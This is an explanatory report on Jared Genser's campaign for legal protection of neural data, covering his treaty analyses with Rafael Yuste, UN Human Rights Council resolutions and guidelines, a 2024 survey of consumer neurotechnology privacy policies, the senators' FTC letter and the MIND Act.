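# Jared Genser's campaign for federal and United Nations rules on brain data

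## Who Jared Genser is and the legal case he made in 2021 and 2022

Jared Genser is an American human rights lawyer who campaigns for legal protection of neural data, the information that devices obtain by measuring the nervous system. He began the campaign at the United Nations in 2021 and later took it to the US federal government. He runs Perseus Strategies, a public interest law firm, and is known for freeing political prisoners. According to Stanford University's *Jared Genser discusses the human rights implications of neurotechnologies*, he has represented five Nobel Peace Prize laureates pro bono, including Liu Xiaobo and Desmond Tutu.

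His partner in the campaign is Rafael Yuste, a Columbia University neuroscientist who led the researchers behind the BRAIN Initiative, a US research programme that President Obama launched in 2013. Both men had won the same leadership prize, and someone on the award committee introduced them, they told the podcast of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The two founded the Neurorights Foundation, with Yuste as chair and Genser as general counsel.

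Yuste came to the subject through an experiment on mice, which he described in Coda Story's *Who owns the rights to your brain*. His team trained mice to lick a spout whenever a screen showed black and white bars. They used one laser to map the neurons that fired in the visual cortex as the mice looked at the bars, and a second to activate the same neurons when the screen showed no bars. The mice still licked the spout. Yuste realised that humans would be able to do this to other humans. Ever since, he and Genser have worried that someone could use neurotechnology (devices that record or change nervous activity) to read a person's brain or write to it.

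### What a decoder can recover

A recording device produces only signals. An EEG headset, for example, measures small voltages at the scalp. To infer words or moods from these voltages, researchers train a machine-learning model on recordings for which they already know the answer, such as the sentence a person was hearing. The model then ranks the possible answers for a new recording. Legal texts differ on whether these inferences count as neural data.

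Implants have produced the most advanced decoding. In 2025, *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* showed that they could decode inner speech, words that a person imagines without trying to say them, in real time in three people with severe speech impairment. Because private thoughts might leak into the output, the decoder stays locked until the user gives a keyword.

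Results from recordings made outside the skull are weaker but improving fast. In *MEG2text*, Yang and Duan reported in November 2026 that their decoder put the right word among its ten best guesses 64% of the time, about 17 percentage points better than an earlier published system. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and costs far more than EEG. Consumer headsets use EEG, which did much worse in a comparison cited by *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026). Matching brain recordings to audio reached a top-ten accuracy of 70.7% with MEG and 25.7% with EEG. A high top-ten score also does not show that a decoder can transcribe exact words. In *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), Yang, Duan and colleagues warn that identifying a candidate, recovering the gist and transcribing exact words require different tests, even though all of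 them produce text. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* (2026) reports that commercial devices now decode broad states such as fatigue or focus.

In Policy Prompt's *Decoding Brain Data*, an interview from about 2025, Genser estimated that one to two percent of EEG data can be decoded, but he didn't say how he measured this. He also predicted a wearable thought-to-text device in perhaps three or four years. The EEG figures give that schedule little support. But his legal argument holds even if the device takes longer, because a company that stores recordings today can run a better decoder on them later.

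### Five rights and three kinds of law

The list of rights that Genser defends is older than his involvement. In 2017 Yuste gathered 25 scientists, ethicists and engineers at Columbia, the Morningside Group, who published their concerns in *Nature*. The Foundation now sets them out as five "neurorights":

- Mental identity: a person's sense of self, which technology should not disrupt.
- Mental agency: free will, or control over one's own decisions.
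- Mental privacy: the ability to keep one's thoughts from disclosure.
- Fair access to mental augmentation: a just distribution of devices that improve memory, perception or other mental capacities.
- Protection from algorithmic bias: safeguards against prejudice in the software that works with brain data.

The legal force of these rights depends on the kind of text that contains them. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. Each major UN human rights treaty has a committee of elected experts who review what states do and hear individuals' complaints against states that have accepted the complaints procedure. The committee can also publish a general comment, a detailed interpretation of an article of its treaty. Soft law guides states without binding them. Examples include General Assembly declarations and the UNESCO "Recommendation", which UN News (2025) described as non-binding guidance.

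### The 2021 article

Genser first set out the full legal case in the journal *Horizons*, with Yuste and Stephanie Herrmann, then a law student working at Perseus Strategies. In *It's Time for Neuro-Rights* (2021), Yuste, Genser and Herrmann argued that the drafters of the existing treaties never foresaw devices that interact directly with the brain. They thought these devices raised two new kinds of problem. People generate most brain data unconsciously, so a person under observation may reveal things unintentionally. Devices that stimulate the brain can also influence behaviour, emotion or memory from within.

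They tested this against the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the 1966 treaty that most states have joined. Article 17 protects privacy and Article 18 protects freedom of thought. They found nothing in the general comments on these two articles about the privacy of thoughts or coercion by technological means, and concluded that there was a "need for new human rights to be created". They wrongly wrote that the comment on Article 17 fails to mention technology. Under that 1988 comment, states must regulate personal information on computers and in data banks, as the same three people noted a year later.

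Yuste and colleagues then gave the UN a list of things to do. In the short term, the Secretary-General and the High Commissioner for Human Rights should:

- set up an expert commission to agree on a definition of neurorights;
- appoint special advisers to collect good regulation and investigate misuse;
- have both consult regularly with the countries that run large research programmes.

In the longer term they asked for:

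- a new treaty, or a protocol adding neurorights to existing ones;
- general comments on neurorights from the treaty committees;
- a special rapporteur, an independent expert who would visit countries and report on violations;
- a specialised UN agency, which would also help to write neurorights into a treaty.

A treaty came first on the long-term list and appeared again at the end. That August, in the Tallberg Foundation's interview *Understanding—and Protecting—Neurorights* (2021), Genser included momentum for a global treaty among the efforts he thought necessary. He also admitted that governments were not yet discussing the subject "in any meaningful way".

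One month later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named neurotechnology in *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for the UN, as a frontier issue where states should clarify how human rights apply. The Neurorights Foundation credits its own meeting with Guterres for that passage, but the Foundation is the only source for this claim.

### Seven treaties, article by article

In May 2022, Genser, Herrmann and Yuste published the detailed version, *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology*, which examines seven UN treaties for protections against the misuse of neurotechnology. Accounts of how the study began differ. *New Report Promotes Innovation and Protects Human Rights in Neurotechnology* (2022), from Columbia News at Yuste's university, says the Secretary-General commissioned it. Genser, Herrmann and Yuste write that the Foundation proposed the analysis after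 talks with senior UN officials.

The seven treaties are the covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, and the conventions on torture, racial discrimination, discrimination against women, the rights of the child and the rights of persons with disabilities. Genser and colleagues left out two other core treaties, on migrant workers and on enforced disappearance, because these "do not as clearly highlight the protection gaps". They therefore chose the treaties partly for how clearly they show gaps, which bears on their conclusion that the treaties are full of them.

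They read each treaty twice. On the first reading they asked how it bears on the five neurorights; on the second they looked for abuses that the five do not cover. Both times they took in the general comments, past decisions on complaints and the reports of UN special rapporteurs as well as the treaty text. Then they sorted the articles into three groups. For the covenant on civil and political rights the sorting came out like this:

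| Group | Articles | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Protects against most misuse | 1(1) and 2, in combination | Self-determination covers identity and agency; the ban on discrimination covers bias and unfair access |
| Could protect, with further interpretation | 7, 8, 9, 14, 17, 18, 19 | The language is broad enough, but the committee's interpretations lag behind the technology |
| Does not protect | 6 | The right to life does not deal with weapons that select targets from a soldier's brain activity |

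The claim in the top row is weaker than it looks, because Article 1 gives self-determination to "all peoples", and the Human Rights Committee, which oversees the covenant, does not accept individual complaints under that article. A person whose headset maker sold her brain recordings could not rely on Article 1 in a complaint to the committee.

Article 18, on freedom of thought, conscience and religion, is an example of the middle group. The text forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to adopt a belief, which already covers some attacks on agency and identity. The committee's general comment of 1993, which Genser and colleagues discuss, gives overt examples of coercion, such as criminal penalties and restrictions on access to education. Someone whose beliefs changed because a device stimulated her brain would have trouble documenting any coercion.

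They also draw on Ahmed Shaheed, then special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief. Shaheed had written in October 2021 that experts broadly thought the law was unprepared. He also warned against "knee-jerk" regulation and reported that neurotechnology could not passively decode thoughts that researchers had not defined in advance. Finally, they point out that neither the committee nor Shaheed explains what "conscience" means. They count this among the largest gaps in the article and ask the committee to define the word to protect mental identity.

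I would not follow them from the undefined word to the gap.

The committee can interpret an undefined term broadly when a case arises, and Genser and colleagues find that broad provisions are easier to apply to neurotechnology than detailed ones. Conscience also usually means moral conviction. One of their examples of damaged identity is a man who, after seven years with an implanted electrode for depression, felt it had disrupted his sense of who he was. He may have kept all his moral convictions, in which case a definition of conscience would do little to help him.

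The case for a gap is more convincing for the torture convention, whose definition of torture requires severe pain or suffering. Forcing an implant on a suspect to get a confession would clearly meet that definition. A headset that extracted the same confession painlessly might not, which would give police a reason to prefer it. Genser and colleagues want the Committee Against Torture to declare that monitoring a person's brain activity without consent is cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Here they call mental privacy an absolute right, which allows no exceptions, but in their discussion of fair trials they would let courts and police collect brain data without consent "under the narrowest circumstances".

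They judge that the seven treaties protect agency best among the neurorights, freedom from algorithmic bias second best, and identity worst. They reason that free will runs throughout human rights law, whereas the treaties and comments do not define the terms that bear on identity. They ranked the rights by legal judgement, without scoring them, and the results are inconsistent in places. They find some protection against bias in five treaties but some protection of agency in only four, even though they rank agency higher. They count the civil and political covenant among those five, but write in their chapter on it that it does not meaningfully address bias. Their definition of identity also changed, from control over one's "physical and mental integrity" in 2021 to a "sense of self" in 2022, which is harder to find in any treaty.

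### From a new treaty to new readings of old ones

In 2022, Genser and colleagues first proposed a common approach across the UN, under the Secretary-General and perhaps with a high-level panel. The treaty committees would write or amend general comments, which should distinguish implants from wearable devices. The General Assembly could adopt a declaration on neurorights as soft law. For companies, they proposed a code of conduct, which could be modeled on an International Labour Organization code for employers and a UN scheme for tracing the supply chains of clothes and shoes.

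Much of this rests on general comments, which a footnote to the study describes as binding on every state that has joined the treaty. Most international lawyers would not call them binding. In its 2010 Diallo judgment, the International Court of Justice gave the Human Rights Committee's interpretations "great weight" but held that it was not obliged to follow them. Outside the Foundation, the academic guidelines *Guiding principles for states on human rights* also suggest updating general comments to clarify freedom of thought and mental integrity.

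The 2022 study recommends that the UN first try reinterpretation and soft law, see how well they work, and only then decide whether the remaining gaps might call for a binding treaty on neurorights. Genser's aim had changed, but he had not abandoned the earlier one; he and his co-authors still allowed that states might update "the provisions themselves". They do not explain the change. One likely influence is a March 2022 background paper from the UN human rights office, which they quote and which put first the question of whether existing law is already sufficient. The change also brought Genser somewhat closer to critics of new rights such as the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, who makes his case in UOC's *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*.

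He has largely kept to the later position. In an opinion piece that September, Genser (2022) asked for wider interpretation of existing treaties and a global code of conduct, but did not call for a new treaty. In a 2024 lecture at Stanford University, he added national and local laws to his proposals. On the EFF podcast in 2025, he said that the Foundation wanted "hard law", meaning law that binds governments and companies, but he was referring to existing treaties and national and state statutes. Internationally, he wanted to "further interpret" the law so that privacy includes mental privacy.

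He also told EFF that once a country ratifies the civil and political covenant, its rights become enforceable domestic law. That overstates the covenant's effect in the United States. The Senate consented to ratification in 1992 with a declaration that the covenant's main articles are not self-executing, so American courts will not enforce them without a further statute. The United States also has not joined the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. An American who buys an EEG headband would gain little from a better general comment until Congress or a state legislature acted on it.

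## The Human Rights Council, from the 2022 resolution to guidelines due in 2027

On 6 October 2022, five months after Genser and his co-authors published their study of the treaties, the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 51/3, *Neurotechnology and human rights*, without a vote. The Council has 47 member states, elected by the General Assembly, and its resolutions do not bind governments. It asked its Advisory Committee, a body of independent experts, to study the "opportunities, challenges and gaps" that neurotechnology creates for human rights. It also cited the passage on neurotechnology in Guterres's *Our Common Agenda*, for which the Foundation claims credit.

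In February 2023 the UN Human Rights Council's Advisory Committee set up a drafting group, which now has 14 members, with Milena Costas Trascasas as rapporteur. The Committee sent out a questionnaire and published its findings in August 2024 as *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology*. It wrote that devices could not yet read minds. It was more worried about inferences, because a company or a police force can act on a guess about someone's emotions or intentions even if the guess is poor. It therefore counted inferences as part of neurodata.

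### Thought, privacy, integrity and fair trial

The Committee began with freedom of thought, which Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. It reasoned that people have an absolute right not to reveal their thoughts, so no public interest can justify interfering with it. If the police detained a man because they inferred from a brain scan that he intended a crime, they would be punishing a thought, which the Committee considers forbidden in all circumstances.

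But the Committee also wrote that people have a right to be free from "impermissible" influence on their thinking, and it left that word to be defined later. The definition matters because an absolute right allows no exceptions, and few people want to ban advertising or schooling, which also influence thoughts. Past cases offer little help because courts and treaty committees have rarely applied the right, which is why the Committee wanted specific standards for it.

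Article 17 allows a state to interfere with privacy when the interests of society require it, although the Committee wanted that condition read strictly. The Committee warned that neurodata can expose sexual orientation, beliefs and emotions, and that companies may store or sell recordings expecting that someone will be able to decode them later. It also wanted privacy to cover more than data, including a person's freedom to make choices about her own life without interference.

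The two articles overlap, and the Committee did not settle which one governs a brain recording. It discussed neurodata mainly under privacy, yet it called mental privacy "a core attribute of freedom of thought". The police may never take a recording from someone's headset without consent if Article 18 governs, but a judge could issue a warrant for it if Article 17 does. Genser and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2022, when they called mental privacy absolute and then made an exception for courts and police.

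Personal integrity has the weakest legal basis of the four rights. The Committee cited Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is not a treaty, and Article 17 of the disability convention, which protects only persons with disabilities. The civil and political covenant does not mention integrity, so the Committee derived it from the ban on torture and the right to security of the person. Yet integrity best fits some of the most troubling cases, such as patients whose sense of identity changes after brain stimulation. Consent is the usual safeguard against such harm, but the Committee doubted that buyers of consumer headsets can give informed consent while the long-term effects are largely unknown.

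The Committee was stricter than Genser on fair trials. The authorities may not pressure an accused person to confess or testify, and the Committee concluded, with no exception for narrow circumstances, that using brain-reading techniques on detainees is "clearly a form of prohibited pressure". It also wrote that existing law prohibits forcibly extracting information from detainees' brains. If so, much of the gap that Genser saw in the torture convention, under which using a painless headset might not count as torture, would matter less in practice. But a government could dismiss this reading fairly easily, because the Advisory Committee only advises the Council and does not oversee any treaty.

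Some police forces already use such methods. According to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026), Indian police have used a brain-wave test since the 2000s. The suspect listens to statements about the crime while wearing an EEG headset, and software checks for signs that she experienced the events. In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing someone to take a related brain-wave test violates the constitutional protection against self-incrimination.

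### Whether the mind needs new rights

The Indian judges relied on an existing right. Scholars of neurotechnology law disagree most about whether existing rights are generally enough, and the Committee had to take a position on that question.

In 2017, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno opened the case for new rights in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, proposing cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Yuste and the Morningside Group published their own proposals the same year. The best argument for new rights is that people cannot hold back the signals their brains produce unconsciously. Privacy law largely assumes that people can choose what to disclose, and a right based on that choice protects them poorly when they cannot.

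Supporters can also point to Chile, which amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a maker of EEG headsets, to delete a former senator's brain data. But the court also relied on the country's older guarantee of privacy, so the case does not show that the amendment was necessary.

Christoph Bublitz and others reply that existing rights already protect the mind and that lawyers should develop them. Their most serious worry is that a new right could weaken existing ones. If states say that people need a new right to mental privacy, a government that has not accepted it can argue that Article 17 never covered brain data. A new treaty could also take years to negotiate and would bind only the states that ratify it, whereas most states have already joined the covenant.

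Defenders of new rights reply that a new treaty can include a clause that preserves existing protections. They also argue that reinterpretation is less secure than it sounds, because a government that dislikes a committee's broad reading of an article can ignore it.

Reinterpreting existing articles looks like the better course for thought, privacy and fair trials, since the articles on them are broad and judges can apply them now. It looks weaker for mental integrity, which no article in the covenant expressly protects. A woman without a disability whose headset altered her personality would have to argue from provisions written for prisoners and torture victims.

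The Committee mostly agreed with Bublitz. It wrote that human rights instruments allow for "evolving interpretations", although it credited the neurorights proposal with showing why clarification was urgent. It then named cognitive freedom, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity as four ideas around which the UN could adapt existing rights. The list matches Ienca and Andorno's almost word for word. It overlaps with the Foundation's on privacy, agency and identity, but leaves out fair access to mental augmentation and protection from algorithmic bias. The Committee discussed both elsewhere, but on augmentation it differed from the Foundation in emphasis, wanting people in need to have priority over healthy people seeking enhancement.

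### From Genser's proposals to the 2025 resolution

Genser and colleagues had concluded that the treaties, general comments and past decisions were together "ill-equipped to protect neurorights". The Committee called human rights an "adequate and flexible principle-based framework". These verdicts are closer than they sound, because the Committee was judging only the principles, while Genser and his co-authors were also judging the detailed standards beneath them. The Committee thought that many of those standards were missing, and warned that current privacy rules might not protect brain data adequately. Both groups wanted new general comments and a non-binding text before anything more ambitious.

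The Committee asked states to consider international bans or moratoria on technologies that carry a risk of abuse, including in the armed forces, law enforcement and criminal justice. Such bans had little place in Genser's main recommendations. The Committee was more hesitant about a special rapporteur, which Genser and colleagues had suggested for neurotechnology. It reported objections that the UN already had too many such mandates and too little money, and that a new expert might contradict the existing ones. It recommended only that the Council keep discussing a mandate on emerging technologies in general.

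The states responded on 2 April 2025 by adopting resolution 58/6, the UN Human Rights Council's *Neurotechnology and human rights* (2025), again without a vote. They welcomed the study and asked the Committee to draft "recommended guidelines for applying the existing human rights framework" to neurotechnology, from conception to deployment. The catalogue entry for the United Nations' draft *Neurotechnology and human rights*, apparently the 2025 text, lists 31 states as sponsors, including Chile, Singapore and the United Kingdom but not the United States.

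| Question | Genser and colleagues, 2022 | UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee, 2024 | UN Human Rights Council, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | "Ill-equipped" | "Adequate and flexible", but its scope needs clarifying | Apply it; regulation may be inadequate |
| New non-binding text | Possible General Assembly resolution or declaration | Guiding principles centred on freedom of thought, by autumn 2025 | Guidelines on applying existing law, by early 2027 |
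| General comments | New or amended ones for each major treaty | New ones, starting with freedom of thought and the integrity of persons with disabilities | No request; treaty committees invited to give the subject "due consideration" |
| Special rapporteur | Consider one for neurotechnology | Keep discussing one for emerging technologies | No provision |
| Bans | Treat monitoring without consent as cruel, inhuman or degrading | Consider international bans or moratoria | No provision |
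| New treaty | Only if gaps remain later | No direct proposal | No provision |
| Companies | Code of conduct | Human rights risk assessments; states to penalise abuse | Reminder of their responsibility to respect rights |

The Council thus took up one of the Committee's main proposals and gave it a later deadline. The 2025 resolution does not contain the word "gaps", which the states had used in 2022 and Genser had put in the title of his study. In the preamble, which assigns no tasks, the states wrote that every neurotechnological intervention on a human being should require explicit consent that the person can withdraw at any time.

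They did not explain why they asked for so little. One likely reason is that a text adopted by consensus can contain only what every member will tolerate, and guidelines on existing law are easier for governments to accept than a ban or a new rapporteur.

The guidelines fit Genser's plan to try reinterpretation before seeking a new treaty. But his plan gave the treaty committees the central role, and the Council only repeated its 2022 invitation to them.

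### The Foundation's part

The Committee's footnotes provide the strongest evidence of the Foundation's influence. The Committee cited the Foundation's market analysis and a UNESCO study when it wrote that private investment had grown from $331 million to $7.3 billion in ten years. It also cited the 2024 survey of consumer companies' privacy practices by Genser, Stephen Damianos and Yuste when it warned that companies collect unknown quantities of personal data and may keep the data until it can be deciphered.

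None of the 97 footnotes to the main text cites Genser's 2022 treaty study, which covers the Committee's subject. Three cite Bublitz, and two cite Timo Istace, a researcher at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, one of them for a paper he wrote with Costas Trascasas, the Committee's rapporteur. The footnotes suggest that the Committee used the Foundation mainly for facts about the industry and looked to others for its legal reasoning, though they are an imperfect measure because experts also learn from meetings and questionnaire replies.

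The Neurorights Foundation claims a larger role. It says it supported the drafting of the 2022 resolution, lobbied for it at a high level and assisted the Committee with its report. It also says it briefed the treaty committee on torture about degrading uses of neurotechnology, and the treaty committee on racial discrimination about biased algorithms and unfair access. It does not say that either briefing led to a general comment.

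The Foundation's most consequential claim is that a meeting with it led to Guterres's passage on neurotechnology. The Council cited that passage in both resolutions, so if the claim is true, the Foundation helped to start the process. None of these claims has been checked against the accounts of the diplomats, UN officials and Committee members involved.

Yuste's influence on the UN is easier to document than Genser's. In *Foundations and principles for the regulation of neurotechnologies*, the UN special rapporteur on privacy, Brian Nougrères (2025), quoted Yuste on why the brain differs from other organs and relied on him to describe the technology's benefits. She also listed five aims for neurorights that match the Foundation's, but she did not cite Genser.

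Brian Nougrères proposed principles for a model law that countries could adapt. She called such a law necessary to protect privacy, according to JURIST's *Lack of international model law for neurotechnology and neurodata raises privacy concerns* (2025). The law would define neurorights as a category of human rights and treat neurodata as highly sensitive. Companies would need a person's express consent, which the person could revoke unless the company had irreversibly separated the data from anything that identified that person. Another passage of the report describes the brain as an identifier as unmistakable as a fingerprint. That is hard to reconcile with the exception, because removing a person's name may not be enough if the recording itself can identify them.

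Her definition of neurodata also differs from the Committee's. Hers covers information obtained from the nervous system and does not mention inferences. Under her draft, a company that deleted a recording but kept its guess about the wearer's mood would still hold personal data, but perhaps not neurodata, which require stronger protection.

At least one government was cautious. In a March 2025 statement to the rapporteur, the UK government (2025) pointed out that British law already gives stronger protection to the most sensitive information, and promised to consider with its data protection regulator whether neurodata need more protection.

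### Waiting for the guidelines

The Committee is due to present its guidelines at the UN Human Rights Council's 64th session in early 2027. Searches in late 2026 found no public draft, and no submission about the guidelines from Genser or the Foundation. The Council's agenda for 24 September 2026 included the Committee's reports on two of its sessions and a study of technology-facilitated violence against women, but no text on neurotechnology. The guidelines were not due by then, so their absence is weak evidence about their progress. The Council has told the Committee to seek the views of all stakeholders and to take account of UNESCO's work, which gives the Foundation a way to contribute.

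The Committee could also draw on the academic *Guiding principles for states on human rights*, which Istace wrote with Sjors Ligthart of Tilburg University. Heilprin's *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind* (2026), written for the Geneva science foundation GESDA, described early debates in Geneva as focused on how established principles apply. He expected coordination to come more from dialogue and standards than from a single treaty.

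Guterres has asked for bans that the Council left out. In a report to the General Assembly dated 27 August 2026, he recommended that states prohibit any compulsory use of neurotechnology in their justice systems, Inside BCI reported. The ban would cover brain-based lie detection and software said to decode thoughts or memories. He also wanted independent scientists to validate neural evidence before courts consider admitting it.

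The concern extends beyond police equipment. According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), Guterres warned that recordings from gaming and wellness headsets could be obtained by governments or end up as evidence in court. His recommendations do not bind states, and they allow for consent under strict scrutiny. An Indian suspect could still volunteer for the brain-wave test to clear his name, but he would need access to an independent lawyer, and the court would have to examine closely whether he had agreed freely.

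## Washington, from the 2024 privacy survey to the FTC letter and the MIND Act

*Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), the survey that the Advisory Committee cited in Geneva, examined the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies that sell neurotechnology directly to consumers. A year later, three US senators cited it when they pressed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, to act on neural data.

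### Thirty companies on paper

The researchers searched the internet for products that consumers could buy and that recorded neural data. They excluded medical devices, products sold only to businesses, and devices that stimulate the brain without measuring it. They seem to have included at least one device of the last kind, a Flow Neuroscience headset for treating depression. The only technology they list for it is electrical stimulation.

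They then collected each company's privacy policy, terms of service and similar agreements, and excluded documents that covered only website visits. From August 2023 they wrote to every company up to three times to ask for any documents they had missed, and eleven replied. Two researchers separately answered the same questions about each document, such as whether users can delete their data, and consulted a third when they disagreed.

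| What the policies and correspondence showed | Companies out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Company appears to have access to users' neural data, with no meaningful limits | 29 |
| Policy mentions neural data explicitly | 13 |
| Company can share personal information with third parties in some circumstances | 20 |
| Policy is unclear about sharing | 9 |
| Company rules out sharing | 1 |
| Company states that it does not sell data | 4 |
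| Users can withdraw consent in some circumstances | 16 |
| Users can delete their data | 14 |
| Policy mentions encryption | 6 |

Some of the survey's conclusions go further than these counts. Genser and colleagues write that 29 of the 30 companies "can and may" transfer data to third parties, but that figure includes the nine whose policies were unclear. An unclear policy gives buyers reason to worry, but it doesn't show that the company shares data. They also report that 60% of the companies tell consumers nothing about how they handle neural data. Their own counts give 17 companies, or 57%: nine whose policies cover the device but not neural data, and eight whose policies cover only the website. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine repeats the 60% figure in its 2026 briefing, *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule*.

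Genser and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only documents, and they make no claims about what companies intend. A company may never share a recording even if its policy allows it to, or may break a strict policy.

In a later investigation, *Science* and the Pulitzer Center found that several companies were using customers' EEG recordings to develop AI models and had at first failed to state this explicitly in their privacy policies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* (November 2026). One was Interaxon, the Canadian maker of the Muse headband and one of the 30 companies in the survey. It trained a model on about 50,000 hours of recordings and said it had removed names and email addresses, according to Tech Times' *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026). Bradbury (2026) reported in *Muse sleep band users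 weren’t told their brain data was training AI* that the company revised its policy after the journalists asked questions.

### From the states to Congress

In 2024 Colorado and then California amended their privacy laws to treat neural data as sensitive. The Neurorights Foundation says it helped draft the Colorado bill and testified for both bills. Both laws cover signals from the peripheral nerves as well as the brain, but California's excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information.

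The Foundation sought similar protection nationally through the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, a bipartisan bill that would have given Americans general rights over their personal data. It says it worked on draft legislation with Senator Maria Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who then chaired the Senate and House commerce committees. It also claims "the key role" in adding neural data to the bill's protected categories. The bill never left committee. The Foundation is the only source for its part in the amendment, although Cantwell later used the survey, which makes some working relationship plausible.

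### Six requests to the FTC

On 28 April 2025 Cantwell, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Senator Edward Markey wrote to the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson. Their letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) published, cites the survey in its first footnote. This citation is the firmest evidence from outside the Foundation that Genser's work has reached federal lawmakers. The Foundation says it "supported the efforts" of the senators, but does not claim to have drafted the letter.

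The senators somewhat overstated the survey's findings. They wrote that a "vast majority" of neurotechnology companies reserve sweeping rights to share brain data, often without the person's knowledge. In the survey, 20 of the 30 companies had reserved a right to share personal information in some circumstances, and the researchers had not studied what users knew.

All three senators belonged to the minority party and could not compel the FTC to act. To see what the FTC could have done with each request, suppose a company sells a sleep headband to adults, and its privacy policy lets it share users' information with partners. The company gives one partner a year of EEG recordings, and the partner trains an AI model on them.

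The senators began with Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC would have a strong case if the headband's box promised that recordings would stay private. If the company made no such promise, the FTC would have to argue that it misled buyers by not mentioning AI training.

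Unfairness would be harder to prove. The FTC must show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. It is hard to say what a sleeper loses when a company trains a model on her recordings. Ferguson emphasised evidence of harm at a workshop in February 2026, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC’s “Measuring Consumer Injuries and Benefits” Workshop*. But the FTC has continued to treat poor data security as unfair even where it could not quantify the injury.

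A successful case usually ends in an order, sometimes with a payment. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over allegedly false claims about an "active listening" advertising service. The FTC can also make a company delete what it built from the data, as it did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Deletion would probably matter more than money to the headband's users.

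However, Section 5 leaves a large gap. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the FTC Act does not require companies to post privacy policies or to let consumers see and delete their data. A company can therefore reduce its risk of breaking a privacy promise by making few of them. Eight of the companies in the survey had no public privacy policy covering their devices.

The second request was for an inquiry under Section 6(b), which lets the FTC order companies to answer detailed questions without accusing them of wrongdoing. The headband maker would have to name its partner, produce the contract and state how many hours of recordings it had handed over, details the survey could not obtain. The FTC cannot punish anyone through the inquiry itself. The senators also asked about data brokers and transfers abroad, especially to companies linked to foreign adversaries. But their request covered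 the "BCI sector", and they had described brain-computer interfaces as systems that translate neural activity into commands. Read literally, that would exclude the maker of a headband that only records sleep.

Third, the senators asked the FTC to clarify how its existing privacy standards apply to neural data, and whether companies' disclosures are "clear and conspicuous", particularly on products used by teenagers. Such guidance would not create new law, but the FTC could use it to warn the headband maker that mentioning partners deep in a privacy policy does not count as informing buyers.

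The fourth request concerned the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information online from a child under 13. The FTC can seek fines for a first violation. The headband maker would be liable only if it had aimed the product at children or knew that a child was using it.

The fifth request, a new regulation, is the only one of these tools that could stop the headband maker regardless of what its policy permitted. The senators wanted limits on secondary uses such as AI training and behavioural profiling. The FTC could, for instance, bar companies from sharing recordings for AI training without separate consent. But before it issues a general rule on unfair or deceptive practices, the FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is widespread, take public comments and offer a hearing. This process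 can take years. The survey would help show that permissive terms are common, but evidence that companies use those terms would have to come from elsewhere, such as a 6(b) inquiry.

Finally, the senators wanted the same basic disclosure standards for implants and wearables, even when a company has anonymised the data. The standards would therefore still apply to the headband maker Interaxon, which said it had removed names from its data. The senators did not say which power the FTC should use. The agency would have particular trouble with implants because it cannot directly regulate medical devices, which fall under the Food and Drug Administration, as Antonopoulos noted in November 2026 in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*.

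Interaxon would make a better target for the FTC than the invented company, because it trained its model before its policy disclosed the practice. The FTC can act against a Canadian company that sells to Americans, but it would still need to show that the omission misled buyers about something they cared about.

### No answer in thirty days

The senators asked for a reply within 30 days. They had received none five months later, according to a September 2025 Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Sens. Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Introduce Legislation to Shield Americans’ Brain Data*. There is no public sign of a reply since then, or of an FTC case, rule or 6(b) inquiry on neural data. There could be an undisclosed investigation, because the FTC usually keeps them confidential. MLex reported that Ferguson declined in mid-2026 to discuss current investigations in detail.

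The FTC did act on related subjects. In September 2025 it used Section 6(b) to question the makers of companion chatbots. In February 2026, while three of its five seats were vacant, it wrote to 13 data brokers about their legal obligations and issued a policy statement on enforcing the children's privacy law, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer (2026). The agency could evidently still open inquiries, which suggests that neural data was a low priority.

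The FTC has rescinded a Biden-era policy that required health apps and smart devices to warn users when their medical data had been breached, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*. The underlying rule appears to survive, because Antonopoulos still listed it in November 2026 as likely to apply to neural data. The rule covers health apps that track sleep, so it is particularly relevant to sleep headbands.

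### The MIND Act

The senators then tried to make part of their request to the FTC a legal requirement. On 29 September 2025 they introduced S. 2925, the U.S. Senate's *Management of Individuals’ Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), or MIND Act. The bill would require the FTC to report to Congress within a year of enactment on how companies collect, use and sell neural data, how far existing law covers it and what further powers the government needs. The FTC would consult other agencies, companies, unions and patient groups, and update its findings every year. The bill authorises $10 million for the work, but Congress would have to provide the money separately.

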